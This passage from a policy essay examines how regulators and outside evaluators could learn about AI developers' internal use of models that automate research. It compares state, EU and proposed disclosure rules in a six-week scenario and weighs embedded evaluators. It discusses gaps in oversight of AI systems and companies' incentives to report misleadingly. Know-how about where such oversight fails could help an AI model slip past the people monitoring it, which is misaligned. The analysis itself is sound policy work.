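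A company could hide details by publishing aggregate figures, such as the share of its compute that goes to research agents without the total, or an index that starts at 100 and rises with use. Combining figures from different companies hides less because there are so few companies. If an average covered two developers, each could use its own figure to work out the other's. California plans to publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2027, but readers will probably recognise any incident that has already been in the news.

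None of these methods ensures that a report is true. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify what a developer writes about its own models. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later and California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. That seems optimistic for a company that believes it is close to a decisive lead, since it would benefit from a misleading report immediately and might be penalized years later or never.

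### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator who worked on site, with access to the company's systems and permission to question staff, could check a report against the company's own records. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power stations, where government inspectors work on site and have access to monitoring data. An evaluator at an AI developer could find out the same day that a new model had started writing training code, and could assess confidential information without publishing it.

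In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). METR's November study is the best public evidence that Anthropic has begun to act on its commitment, although redactions prevent readers from checking part of the assessment. One study also doesn't establish that evaluators will have the same access for the next model.

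It is less clear how far OpenAI has carried out its pledge. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and METR's review of four companies' internal models both came before the pledge.

Evaluators would depend less on a company's goodwill if they had a legal right of access and the company couldn't decide alone what to redact. Illinois comes closest to this with its compulsory audits, but an auditor who visits once a year could still miss a model that staff began using in February and replaced in June.

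### A model used in house for six weeks

Suppose a large developer that has signed the European Code lets its researchers use a new model on March 1, 2027. The model writes training code and runs experiments for its successor. The company releases the new model six weeks later, on April 12, and nothing goes wrong in between.

The state agencies may hear about the model before or after customers do, depending on when the company's quarterly summaries are due. If the company last sent summaries on January 1, the next ones are due on April 1, 31 days into the gap. If it last sent them on February 1, the next ones are due on May 1, when the model has been on sale for 19 days. A quarterly deadline falls within a given six-week period a little less than half the time. The summaries must cover the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, but need not include how much research the model has done.

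| Rule or proposal | March 1 to April 11 | On or after April 12 |
|---|---|---|
| California | A confidential risk summary, if the deadline falls in this period | The public gets a report on the model, without the date of first internal use |
| New York | The same kind of summary; the state already has the company's disclosure statement | The public gets a similar report |
| Illinois | The same kind of summary | The public gets a similar report; no audit is due until 2028 |
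| European Union | Probably nothing about this particular model | The AI Office learns privately how the company used the model, including to develop others |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | The regulator gets a full safety case by March 15, with measures of research automation | Quarterly updates, with redacted summaries for the public |
| Charnock and colleagues | A report when the new use begins, if the change is significant | Further reports at least every 90 days, with a public summary of tasks, autonomy and human review |
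| Embedded evaluator | Direct access from March 1 or earlier | Continued access, and published findings if the contract allows them |

Under current laws, only the European AI Office should certainly learn about the research use, and it finds out when the six weeks are over. The public might never find out. Under either of the fuller schemes, a regulator would find out while the model was still in house, and the disclosure would cover what the model did as well as how dangerous it was.

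Two weeks is still a long time if research is moving fast. If the developer's research runs at 1.5 times its normal speed and its rivals' at 1.2 times, the developer gains about four days of progress on them by March 15. If the speed-ups are 10 and 5, it gains ten weeks, and the model may already have shaped much of its successor. To act before that happened, a regulator would need the safety case before March 1, and Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to assess a model by then.
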